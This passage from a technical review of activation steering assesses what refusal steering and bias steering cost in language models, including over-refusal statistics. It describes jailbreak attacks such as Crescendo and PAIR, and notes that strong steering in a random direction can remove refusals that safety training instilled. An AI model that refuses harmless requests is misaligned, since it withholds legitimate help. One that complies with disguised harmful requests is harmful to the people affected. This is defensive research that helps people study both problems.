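Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, and hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered. Raj used few prompts and nobody checked the judge against human ratings, so the small differences may be noise. Some of Llama 3.1's steered answers also failed to end within 4,096 tokens, including 7 of 24 when it was steered away from refusal.

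These results matter because, in the calculation at the start of this section, a little steering is worthwhile only if a is positive. A vector can have a positive a on multiple-choice questions but a zero or negative a in the conversations where the developer wants to use it. In that case the best coefficient is zero, however small the loss in helpfulness.

### Half the typical norm for one concept

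Raj fixed the relative strength at 0.20 to compare depths, not because it was optimal. A separate experiment steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a single feature at layer 15 to make it bring the Eiffel Tower into its answers, and the best relative strength was about 0.5. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and reading fluently.

When the steering coefficient was well below half the typical activation norm, the model almost never mentioned the tower. When it was well above that level, the answers broke down into strings such as "E E E E E". Even the best coefficient was a poor compromise, scoring about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. Instructing the model in the prompt to mention the tower did much better on all three measures.

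Whether this coefficient is best depends on how the scores are combined. The experiment used the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a model that never mentions the tower scores zero overall. The ordinary average gives 1.08 for the steered model and about 1.33 for the unsteered one, which scores close to 0, 2 and 2. By that measure, one shouldn't steer at all. The choice of average sets the trade-off between the scores, as the weight w does, but implicitly.

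The result also fits the prediction for a model that starts at an extreme. An ordinary answer has almost no chance of mentioning the Eiffel Tower, so small vectors have no effect, and the text is already getting worse by the time an effect appears. Raj's task was much easier because it only required shifting probability between two prepared answers. This difference in targets could explain much of the gap between 0.20 and 0.5.

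A single coefficient didn't suit all prompts either. When the user asked the model who it was, a coefficient of 8 worked and 11 produced gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked. The figure of one half comes from one feature in one model, so it is more useful as a starting point for a search than as a rule. Anthropic found a range of −5 to 5 usable for its own features, but it measured that range in different units, so the same caution applies.

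### Choosing an operating point

A developer who picks the coefficient with the strongest effect and then checks how much helpfulness is lost can end up with an unusable setting. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this order to test how reliable common steering methods are. For each method, they chose the coefficient that gave the most control on calibration questions, then tested control, general ability and robustness with that coefficient fixed.

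On a hallucination test with Llama 2 7B Chat, the mean-difference vector raised the share of target answers from 58% to 84%. Two methods that use principal components lowered it to 28%, so calibration doesn't guarantee an effect in the right direction. These two methods also reduced scores on general benchmarks more, and more consistently, than the mean-difference vector did. Since Wolf and colleagues use principal components, their results may overstate how much steering with mean differences reduces helpfulness. The mean-difference vector also weakened when Ding and colleagues added a role-play instruction, with its control score falling from 0.78 to 0.67.

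Taken together, these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. **Set the budget first.** Decide which abilities to protect and how much of each one can be lost before looking at any results. The protected tests should include tasks with long answers, such as arithmetic or code, and harmless requests that the model might refuse.
2. **Collect enough questions.** If steering changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, 1,500 questions measure the change in accuracy to within about 1.6 points, which is too coarse for a 1-point budget. Getting within half a point takes about 15,000.
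3. **Keep the data apart.** Use one set of examples to compute the vector, another to choose the layer and coefficient, and a third for the final test.
4. **Shortlist a few layers.** Find the layers with the largest effect on the target behaviour, then compare their costs as well. This goes a step beyond Raj's procedure, which fixed the layer before measuring any cost.
5. **Find the upper limit.** *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* recommends searching only below the strength at which the model clearly degenerates, for example because its output no longer depends on the prompt.
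6. **Choose the coefficient.** Among the values that meet the budget on every protected test, including zero, take the one with the largest effect. If several do about equally well, Ding and colleagues prefer one whose neighbours also work to an isolated peak, which may be a fluke.
7. **Fix the setting and test it again.** Use new questions, free-form answers and reworded prompts. If the setting fails, the developer should leave the model unsteered or start again with fresh test data, because adjusting the coefficient until it passes would turn the final test into another round of selection.

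## What does steering against harmful requests and attacks cost?

Steering towards refusal makes a model refuse more attacks, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests and answer ordinary questions less accurately. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, for example, one setting raised refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 91%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6% to 41% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 percentage points. Methods published in 2026 protect multiple-choice scores better, but they still make models worse at following instructions, and researchers have hardly tested them against attackers who adapt.

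### Why the same push refuses harmless requests

A chat model with safety training refuses most plainly harmful requests. An attack, often called a jailbreak, disguises or rewords such a request so that the model complies. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the features of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same harmful words with and without a jailbreak around them. The 25 features they ranked highest were all less active inside the jailbreak, and 19 did not activate there at all.

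A vector that restores this activity, or that pushes the model directly towards refusal, can cancel part of an attack's effect. Zou and colleagues had already used a harmlessness vector as a defence in *Representation Engineering* (2023). But steering adds the same vector to every request, including harmless ones.

Suppose a vector multiplies the odds of refusal by 20 for every request. If an attack has lowered the chance that the model refuses a harmful request to 20%, steering raises it to 83%. The chance of refusing an ordinary harmless request rises from 1% to 17%. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", might also go from 20% to 83%. This vector makes the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would require multiplying the odds of refusal by more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

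Over-refusal grows linearly with the size of a small steering vector, not quadratically as the loss of helpfulness does. A small push changes the chance of refusal, p, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the attacked request and about 0.01 for the ordinary one. However small the vector is, refusals of ordinary requests therefore rise by about 1 point for every 16 points of extra refusal on the attack. If fewer than about one request in 17 is an attack, steering adds more wrongful refusals than rightful ones.

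That may still be a good trade, since a harmful answer can be much worse than a needless refusal. But Wolf and colleagues' case for small vectors depends on the loss in helpfulness shrinking faster than the gain in alignment as the vector gets smaller, and over-refusal shrinks only as fast as the gain.

Steering also lowers accuracy on questions that the model still answers. This happens because steering disturbs unrelated logits, so a vector that disturbs them less could reduce the loss in accuracy even if the model over-refused just as often.

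### One refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the first detailed account of both costs. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the hidden states after Phi-3 Mini's sixth layer. To find features linked to refusal, they recorded which were active while the model refused one request for weapon-making instructions. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They tested candidates from these on 250 prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently.

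They then clamped this feature, fixing its activation at a constant value instead of adding a constant amount to it. Clamping at 12 adds 12 units of the feature's direction where the feature was inactive, but only 4 where its activation was already 8. Clamping therefore adds less to requests that already activate the refusal feature.

O'Brien and colleagues used two sets of single-turn prompts. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead a model into complying or refusing. XSTest contains plainly harmful requests and harmless ones that only sound dangerous. They also ran Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns, on five harmful topics.

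| Measure | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Crescendo attack success | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
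| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe a setting of 10 as balanced. Even at that setting, refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts rose by 35 percentage points, slightly more than the 32-point rise for harmful ones. Crescendo attacks still succeeded 43% of the time on average, and on one of the five topics they succeeded slightly more often than without steering.

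Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts by only 5 points. It more than tripled the loss on MMLU, from 10 points to 33, and nearly quadrupled the loss on GSM8K, from 13 to 47. At 12, the model had lost three quarters of its margin over guessing on MMLU. If the losses were quadratic, they would have grown by only 44%. A feature's clamp value isn't exactly a steering coefficient, but for a feature that is inactive on most text, the difference is too small to explain growth this fast. Both settings are probably well outside the range in which a quadratic law could hold.

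O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. The model got more questions wrong, including in harmless subjects such as mathematics. On MMLU it chose C much more often than any other letter, as one would expect if the vector had started to influence its answers more than the questions did.

Over-refusal and lost accuracy do not always occur together. The safety instruction made the model refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts, yet accuracy hardly changed on MMLU and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. The instruction also reduced Crescendo's success rate more than either clamp did, but on harmful WildGuard prompts it was much less effective than steering.

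### An unrelated feature also lowered accuracy

To test whether accuracy fell because caution interferes with reasoning, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a different feature, which made Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy whatever the question was. Benchmark accuracy fell again, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The model also began to invent facts, claiming that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

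So the loss of accuracy comes from forcing a feature to be strongly active where the model wouldn't normally use it, not from safety as such. This fits Wolf and colleagues' noise assumption, which doesn't depend on what the vector is for. A different way of steering towards refusal might disturb the model less, and so lose less accuracy.

The control tests only one feature, and clamping features to the same value may not disturb the model equally, so it can't show whether refusal features are more or less damaging than others. It also provides no evidence about over-refusal, where the model applies the intended behaviour, refusal, to harmless requests.

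A smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern at a clamp of 2.5. Refusals rose from 60% to 80% on harmful WildGuard prompts and from 3% to 12% on harmless ones. MMLU scores fell by 9 points and GSM8K scores by 18. The paper also reports a 60.65% refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts, but this may be a copying error because it matches the GSM8K score in the same row.

### Harmless prompts move at least as far

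Refusal rates can be misleading about how selective a steering vector is, because harmful and harmless prompts have different refusal rates before steering. A vector that affected both equally would raise the log-odds of refusal by about the same amount on each, while a selective vector would raise them more on harmful prompts.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide more data for this comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They steered two small chat models, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, by adding the direction of one refusal feature at a single layer. They wanted to show that the feature controls refusal, so they tried to make the models refuse every request, harmful or not. The last two columns below give changes in the log-odds of refusal, calculated from the refusal rates for these models and Phi-3 Mini.

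| Model and test | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Rise in log-odds, harmful | Rise in log-odds, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini at 12, WildGuard | 58% → 96% | 6% → 68% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini at 12, XSTest | 91% → 94% | 22% → 46% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, WildGuard | 26% → 40% | 4% → 18% | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuard | 41% → 55% | 4% → 31% | 0.6 | 2.3 |
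| Qwen3 4B, XSTest | 69% → 95% | 3% → 52% | 2.2 | 3.5 |

Steering moved the harmless prompts further in every row. This doesn't prove that it pushes each harmless prompt harder, because the figures are averages over many prompts, and the log-odds of an average rise less when the individual prompts vary a lot. But the figures give no sign that steering with a fixed refusal feature spares harmless requests.

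He and colleagues also steered with a random feature, and the models nearly stopped refusing. On harmful XSTest prompts, Qwen3 4B's refusal rate fell from 69% to 2%. The test detects refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it would count garbled text as compliance. Even so, strong steering in an arbitrary direction can evidently remove refusals that safety training instilled, which is a reason to check refusal when steering for other aims.

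### A vector built from many features

Assogba and colleagues, mainly at Apple, argue that earlier attempts failed partly because they relied on only a few features. Their method, CC-Delta, uses tens or hundreds. It starts with pairs of prompts, one with a harmful request alone and the other with the same request inside a jailbreak. It compares features only on the words both prompts share, which removes much of the difference in style and format. A statistical test then keeps the features that shift consistently in one direction, and steering moves them back by their average shift.

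This method is equivalent to adding an ordinary steering vector. The autoencoder's output is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant, so changing any set of features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. Assogba and colleagues verified this and found that adding the precomputed vector was 13 to 29 times as fast as running the autoencoder at each token. Any advantage over a mean-difference vector therefore comes from the choice of direction.

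They tested four chat models on twelve kinds of attack, using five to build the vector and the other seven only for testing. Their safety score is 1 minus the average harmfulness that two automatic judges assign to the answers. They measured utility with MMLU, fluency and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its answer. They looked for the safest setting that lost no more than a given amount on any of the three, much like Raj's capability budget.

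With a limit of 10 points, the results were as follows.

| Model | Safety score, unsteered | CC-Delta | Mean-difference vector | MMLU change with CC-Delta | IFEval change with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | −1.0 | −9.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | −2.6 | −9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | −0.6 | −7.4 |

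CC-Delta gave the better trade-off between safety and utility in all four models, though only barely in Gemma 2 9B. Its advantage was clearest on the seven kinds of attack that were not used to build the vector. Ablations on Llama 3.1 suggest that how the features are selected matters more than the autoencoder itself. Without both the word matching and the statistical test, steering in feature space produced high safety but low utility.

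The main loss is now in instruction following rather than knowledge. MMLU scores hardly changed, but IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points, and Assogba and colleagues found that they fell roughly linearly as safety rose. Many jailbreaks work through instructions, so a vector that counteracts them may make a model less responsive to instructions in general. A linear loss like this behaves like the steady bias in the earlier calculation of the best coefficient, so weaker steering doesn't reduce the amount of instruction following lost for each gain in safety.

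With no limit on the loss, the safety score rose to about 99 in every model, while fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100. The high safety scores came mostly from unreadable text. MMLU fell by 31 points in Gemma 2 9B but much less in two other models. Llama 3.1 dropped only from 68.2 to 64.4, even though its fluency fell to zero, and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point. MMLU, which is Wolf and colleagues' main helpfulness test, could therefore show only a modest loss for a model that can no longer write readable text.

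Assogba and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, using about 16,000 prompts for each setting. They report that as safety rose, compliance with these prompts fell more slowly than IFEval scores or fluency. This is encouraging, but they show the results only as a chart.

A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly raised the safety score by 6 to 11 points and lowered average utility by at most 0.2 points. In Llama 3.1, the safety score was 77.3 with the reminder and 74.1 with CC-Delta. Steering raised the score more than the reminder did in the other three models, but developers who need only a modest gain may not need steering.

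### Features chosen separately for each prompt

A fixed vector has to suit every attack, but *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) chooses some features separately for each prompt. (This is a different group from the Ding and colleagues who wrote *FaithSteer-BENCH*.) The method first runs the model without steering, finds the features that contribute most to the start of its answer, and sets them to zero when the model generates again. It also strengthens a few fixed refusal features over the first eight tokens, so that the model begins a refusal instead of producing a vague or broken reply.

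The researchers built GUISE to test REINS. It contains 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, each with a harmless counterpart in the same setting. They used 600 for calibration and 300 for the test. Without steering, the base version of Qwen3.5 4B gave harmful answers to 90.3% of the test prompts. REINS reduced that rate to 26.3% and raised clear refusals from 3.7% to 63.7%, while broken outputs rose only from 0.3% to 2.7%. Two other judge models rated between 20% and 26% of the steered answers as harmful.

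Refusals of the harmless counterparts rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. Before steering, the model refused both kinds of prompt equally rarely, so the increases can be compared directly. The log-odds of refusal rose by 3.8 on the harmful prompts and 2.0 on the harmless ones, whereas steering with fixed refusal features raised them more on harmless prompts. Choosing features separately for each prompt seems to make steering more selective, although the model still refused more than a fifth of these harmless requests.

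The abstract of *REINS* describes general capabilities as largely preserved, which is fair for the multiple-choice results but not for the free-text results. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 7.25 to 3.15, and the share of IFEval prompts that the model followed strictly fell from 42% to 21%. A version that steers only when the prompt looks harmful avoided nearly all of these losses.

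Ding, Xu and colleagues also report that REINS did much better than the 2024 refusal-feature method, which left 65% of answers harmful and 19% broken. But their version of that method suppressed 40 features associated with harmful prompts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified one feature associated with refusal, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the original method works.

REINS reduced harmful answers to below 7% on three other sets of harmful prompts, most of them less disguised. It did worse on Gemma 3 1B, the only chat model the researchers steered. On that model, harmful answers to GUISE prompts fell from 82% to 52%, and broken outputs rose from 0.3% to 8%.

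### The studies side by side

| Study and model | Setting | Safety gain | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | Clamp at 10 | Harmful prompts refused: 58% → 91% | 6% → 41% | MMLU: 68.8 → 58.6 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Phi-3 Mini | Clamp at 12 | Harmful prompts refused: 58% → 96% | 6% → 68% | MMLU: 68.8 → 36.0 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Clamp at 2.5 | Harmful prompts refused: 60% → 80% | 3% → 12% | MMLU: 68.0 → 59.1 |
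| He and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | One feature | Harmful prompts refused: 41% → 55% | 4% → 31% | Not reported |
| Assogba and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Limit of 10 points | Safety score: 67.5 → 74.1 | Chart only | MMLU: 68.2 → 67.4; IFEval: 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Assogba and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Limit of 10 points | Safety score: 53.3 → 70.4 | Chart only | MMLU: 74.3 → 73.7; IFEval: 80.2 → 72.8 |
| Ding, Xu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B Base | Every prompt | Harmful answers: 90% → 26% | 4% → 22% | MMLU-Pro: 50.0 → 45.4; IFEval: 42 → 21 |

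The gains in the safety columns were measured with different prompts and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The closest to a direct comparison is on Llama 3.1 8B, where CC-Delta lowered the MMLU score by 1 point and the single refusal feature lowered it by 9. But CC-Delta was run at a gentler setting and produced a smaller safety gain, measured on a different scale, so its smaller MMLU loss may come partly from steering less.

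### Attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail once attackers change their prompts in response to it. GUISE can't test for this, because its prompts are tailored to the unsteered model and not to REINS. Its makers revised them until most worked on the unsteered model.

Assogba and colleagues tested steering against PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts according to the target's answers. PAIR lowered the unsteered models' safety scores to between 0.17 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. When utility could fall by at most 10 points, CC-Delta raised these scores to only 0.25 to 0.36. With a 25-point limit, it raised them to between 0.63 and 0.68 in three models, but to only 0.34 in Gemma 2 9B. The mean-difference vector did worse at both limits in every model.

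So resisting PAIR well required a large loss. Even these scores may be too favourable, because the paper doesn't make clear whether PAIR revised its prompts against the steered model or the researchers reused prompts developed against the original. Only prompts developed against the steered model would show how well steering resists an attacker who can adapt to it. The attacker doesn't know the vector in either case, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the vector out.

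The same experiments tested OpenAI's moderation service, a filter that checks each prompt before the model answers. Against PAIR, the filter raised safety scores to between 0.36 and 0.39, slightly higher in every model than CC-Delta with the 10-point limit. Its lead was larger against the other twelve attacks, where it scored 0.79 to 0.84 and CC-Delta scored 0.63 to 0.74. CC-Delta could score higher than the filter only by giving up more utility. The filter's own effect on utility is unknown because Assogba and colleagues gave it the undefended model's utility scores, which don't account for any harmless requests the filter wrongly blocks.

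## What does steering against social bias cost?

At moderate strengths, steering against social bias has usually lowered exam scores by less than 5 percentage points. It can also make a model reply "can't tell" when the text plainly gives the answer, an error that the usual bias scores don't penalize. Tests from 2026 confirm that some models can be steered over a range of strengths without much loss in exam scores, but they don't show that bias always falls much within that range.

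### One question in two forms

Most of these studies use BBQ, which has about 58,000 questions on nine kinds of bias and two combinations, such as race with gender. In one question, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting planned for the next morning, and the model has to answer who forgot about it. In this ambiguous form, the correct answer is "can't tell". The clear form adds a sentence that gives the answer, for example that the 29-year-old overslept while the 62-year-old waited at the office. The correct answer is then "the 29-year-old", and "can't tell" is wrong. BBQ also reverses its questions (who *remembered* the meeting?), so a model doesn't look biased just because it tends to name the older person.

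BBQ has a separate bias score for each form. Suppose a model names a person in a share *a* of its answers, and a share *p* of those follow the stereotype. On clear questions the score is 2p − 1, which leaves out "can't tell" replies altogether. On ambiguous questions, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, point out, it is

a · (2p − 1).

A model that names someone 90% of the time and follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers scores 0.9 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.36. If the model becomes fairer and follows the stereotype in only 60% of those answers, the score halves to 0.18. The score also halves if the model still follows the stereotype in 70% of those answers but names someone only 45% of the time.

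Both changes are improvements on ambiguous questions. But a model that has only become less willing to answer may also stop answering clear questions, which would lower its accuracy on them without affecting either bias score.

Models with similar bias scores can behave differently even without steering. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B both have high scores for age bias, but *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) finds that Gemma leans more strongly towards the stereotype. Ordinary training can also make models reluctant to answer. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly makes models abstain.

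### Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the main early test of bias steering on a production model. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them related to social bias or political ideology, at nine steering factors between −20 and 20. It measured knowledge with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research.

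MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 for all 29 features. Outside that range it dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The range was similar on PubMedQA. A loss that grew with the square of the steering factor would produce a similar pattern, because at a factor of 5 it would be one sixteenth of its size at 20. Anthropic estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question and warns that the noise could hide subtle effects, so the results don't rule out a small loss inside the range.

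The model's writing can change before its MMLU score does. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) shows three replies to a request to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude offered six endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at a factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and a short explanation of why people use that pronoun for nurses. At a factor of 12, it talked about women in elementary teaching and never finished the sentence.

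Two features tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories that Anthropic tested. At a steering factor of 5, "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7% (apparently percentage points), without reducing accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" also lowered bias, most of all for age, disability and physical appearance, but accuracy fell slightly. A more neutral model should do better on ambiguous questions, so the fall suggests that the model got more of the unambiguous ones wrong.

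Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest, since a label describes the texts on which a feature is active and not its effect on the output. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9%.

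Prompts had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues replaced a prompt that mildly supported abortion rights with one that mildly opposed them, anti-immigration answers rose from 16% to 51%.

Besides the noise, Anthropic notes that multiple-choice tests capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour, and that 29 features are a tiny sample of the millions available. The steering also affected how the model processed the user's question, as well as its answer, and Anthropic did not compare features with ordinary steering vectors. It concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

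### FairSteer and its bias detector

Anthropic steered the model on every question, whereas Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, steered only when a detector found signs of bias. The detector is a linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the prompt's last token. They trained it on cases where a model had chosen either a stereotyped or a neutral answer, and it distinguished the two with over 90% accuracy at middle layers.

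If the detector gives a probability below 50% that the state is unbiased, FairSteer adds a vector at one layer, between the 13th and the 15th. The vector is the mean difference over 110 contrast pairs from BBQ. FairSteer adds it unscaled, so there is no coefficient to tune.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested six chat models on BBQ and three other bias datasets. The table gives the BBQ results for prompts without worked examples. The bias scores are on a scale from −100 to 100.

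| Model | BBQ accuracy: unsteered | Vector on every question | Vector with detector | Ambiguous bias score, same order | MMLU change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% | 2.4, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.40 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% | 5.9, 0.1, −0.8 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% | 13.6, 0.7, 1.5 | −0.03 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% | 6.8, 0.3, 1.5 | −0.31 |
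| Vicuna 13B | 63.7% | 55.5% | 77.7% | 5.0, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% | 10.3, 2.3, 3.8 | +0.01 |

(The two Vicuna models have identical results for the vector without the detector, so one row is probably a copying error.)

Knowledge scores hardly changed. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points on ARC and 0.2 points on OpenBookQA, which tests the use of given science facts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 34.7 to 36.6 in Vicuna 7B and changed by less than 0.5 in the other models.

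These results show that the whole system does not change exam answers, but not that the vector is harmless. The detector's training data included 10,266 MMLU examples, so it may have left MMLU questions unsteered. ARC and OpenBookQA are better tests because the detector wasn't trained on them. Li, Fan and colleagues tested the vector without the detector only on BBQ, so the vector's own effect on exam answers remains unknown.

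On BBQ, the vector alone brought Llama 3's bias score on ambiguous questions close to zero but lowered its accuracy by 9 points. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always replied "can't tell" would be 50% accurate. The six models' accuracies ranged from 32% to 71% without steering and from 39% to 62% with the vector applied to every question, as one would expect if the vector made all of them say "can't tell" more often.

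The detector raised accuracy well above that level, but Li, Fan and colleagues had used all of BBQ to train and validate it. UNQOVER, another set of bias questions, is a fairer test. Accuracy there rose in all six models; in Llama 3, it went from 21% to 58%. The gains were smaller on the two datasets without a "can't tell" option. On CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, the stereotype score fell by 0.4 to 1.5 points from about 70. On CEB, a text-continuation task, GPT-4's bias ratings of the text fell by 0.2 to 6.1 points out of 100.

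The way FairSteer builds its vector may explain this pattern. In the example pair that Li, Fan and colleagues give, the unbiased answer is "Not enough information", so the vector points at least partly towards abstaining.

### Is there a range in which bias falls cheaply?

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues give the clearest evidence for such a range in *Shifting Perspectives* (2025; final version 2026). They made eight vectors for Mistral 7B, one per kind of bias, and tried coefficients from −2 to 2. The best coefficient was 1.6, which raised accuracy on BBQ validation questions by 13.6 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.8. Beyond 1.6, accuracy fell on both benchmarks.

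On new questions, BBQ accuracy still rose, from 52% to 65% on average, with the largest gain for age (41% to 67%) and the smallest for religion (51% to 58%). MMLU accuracy fell from 50.7% to 46.8%. But Siddique and colleagues don't report results for ambiguous and clear questions separately. If their test set is split evenly between the two, a model couldn't reach 65% by always abstaining, but it could by getting every ambiguous question right and only 30% of the clear ones.

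They found that steering did much less damage than the alternatives. Fine-tuning on the same data lowered MMLU accuracy to 27.3%, and an instruction to be fair and unbiased lowered it to 34.4%. The drop from the instruction is surprising, because a safety instruction barely changed Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score. It may partly reflect how Mistral formatted its answers.

Li, Song and colleagues did separate the two forms, in five models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted a multiple α of the hidden state's own component along the bias direction, rather than adding a fixed vector. Setting α to 1 removes the component. Their main setting, α = 8, is strong steering, since it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The next table shows four of the eleven categories for Qwen2.5 7B. Its fourth column is the ambiguous score divided by the share answered, which equals 2p − 1.

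| Category | Ambiguous bias score | Ambiguous questions answered | Lean towards the stereotype when answering | Clear bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.373 → 0.020 | 89% → 54% | 0.42 → 0.04 | 0.065 → 0.019 |
| Age | 0.344 → 0.101 | 98% → 65% | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.007 → 0.027 |
| Race | 0.076 → 0.017 | 91% → 90% | 0.08 → 0.02 | −0.023 → −0.051 |
| Religion | 0.075 → 0.072 | 85% → 49% | 0.09 → 0.15 | 0.017 → 0.075 |

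Li, Song and colleagues argue that the apparent reduction in bias comes mainly from the model answering less. In their own results for ambiguous questions, however, the model's answers leaned less toward stereotypes in ten of the eleven categories, and in each of those this accounts for more of the fall in the bias score than the drop in answering does. The exception is religion, where the score barely changed because the model answered far fewer questions but followed the stereotype more often when it did answer.

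Steering did not make the clear questions fairer overall. The score fell in eight categories, but in four of those it was already below zero, so bias against the stereotype increased. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures bias by the score's distance from zero, so that such a fall does not count as an improvement. By that measure, bias fell in four categories, rose in six and stayed the same in one. All the scores were close to zero before steering, so there was little bias to reduce.

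Steering against social bias can make a model less accurate on clear questions. In a test covering six categories, steering changed the model's answer to "can't tell" on 23.1% of ambiguous questions, where that answer is correct, and on 20.8% of clear ones, where it is wrong. Steering therefore had nearly the same effect on both kinds of question. For religion, it changed the answer on 83% of clear questions, and accuracy on them fell from 48% to 8%.

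Steering's effect on unrelated tasks varied a great deal between models. At α = 8, MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.8% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 43.0% to 41.0% in the 1.5B version, but rose by a point in Mistral 7B. With only 400 questions, the last two changes may be noise. MMLU accuracy did not fall at strengths up to α = 2, although Qwen2.5 7B's perplexity had already risen by 30%. Weaker steering may not reduce bias much, however. In a separate test on new question templates, the vector at α = 4 slightly strengthened Qwen's preference for stereotyped answers.

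Steering did less damage when Li, Song and colleagues computed the direction from the gradients of the answer logits. At α = 8, MMLU accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary direction in the same test, and accuracy on clear questions rose slightly. But the preference for stereotyped answers fell by only 1.6 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, where the ordinary direction had caused little abstention, the new one slightly increased that preference. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which reduces bias without changing the prompt, also reports less bias on ambiguous questions with minimal loss of accuracy on clear ones. Reducing bias therefore doesn't have to make a model abstain on clear questions.

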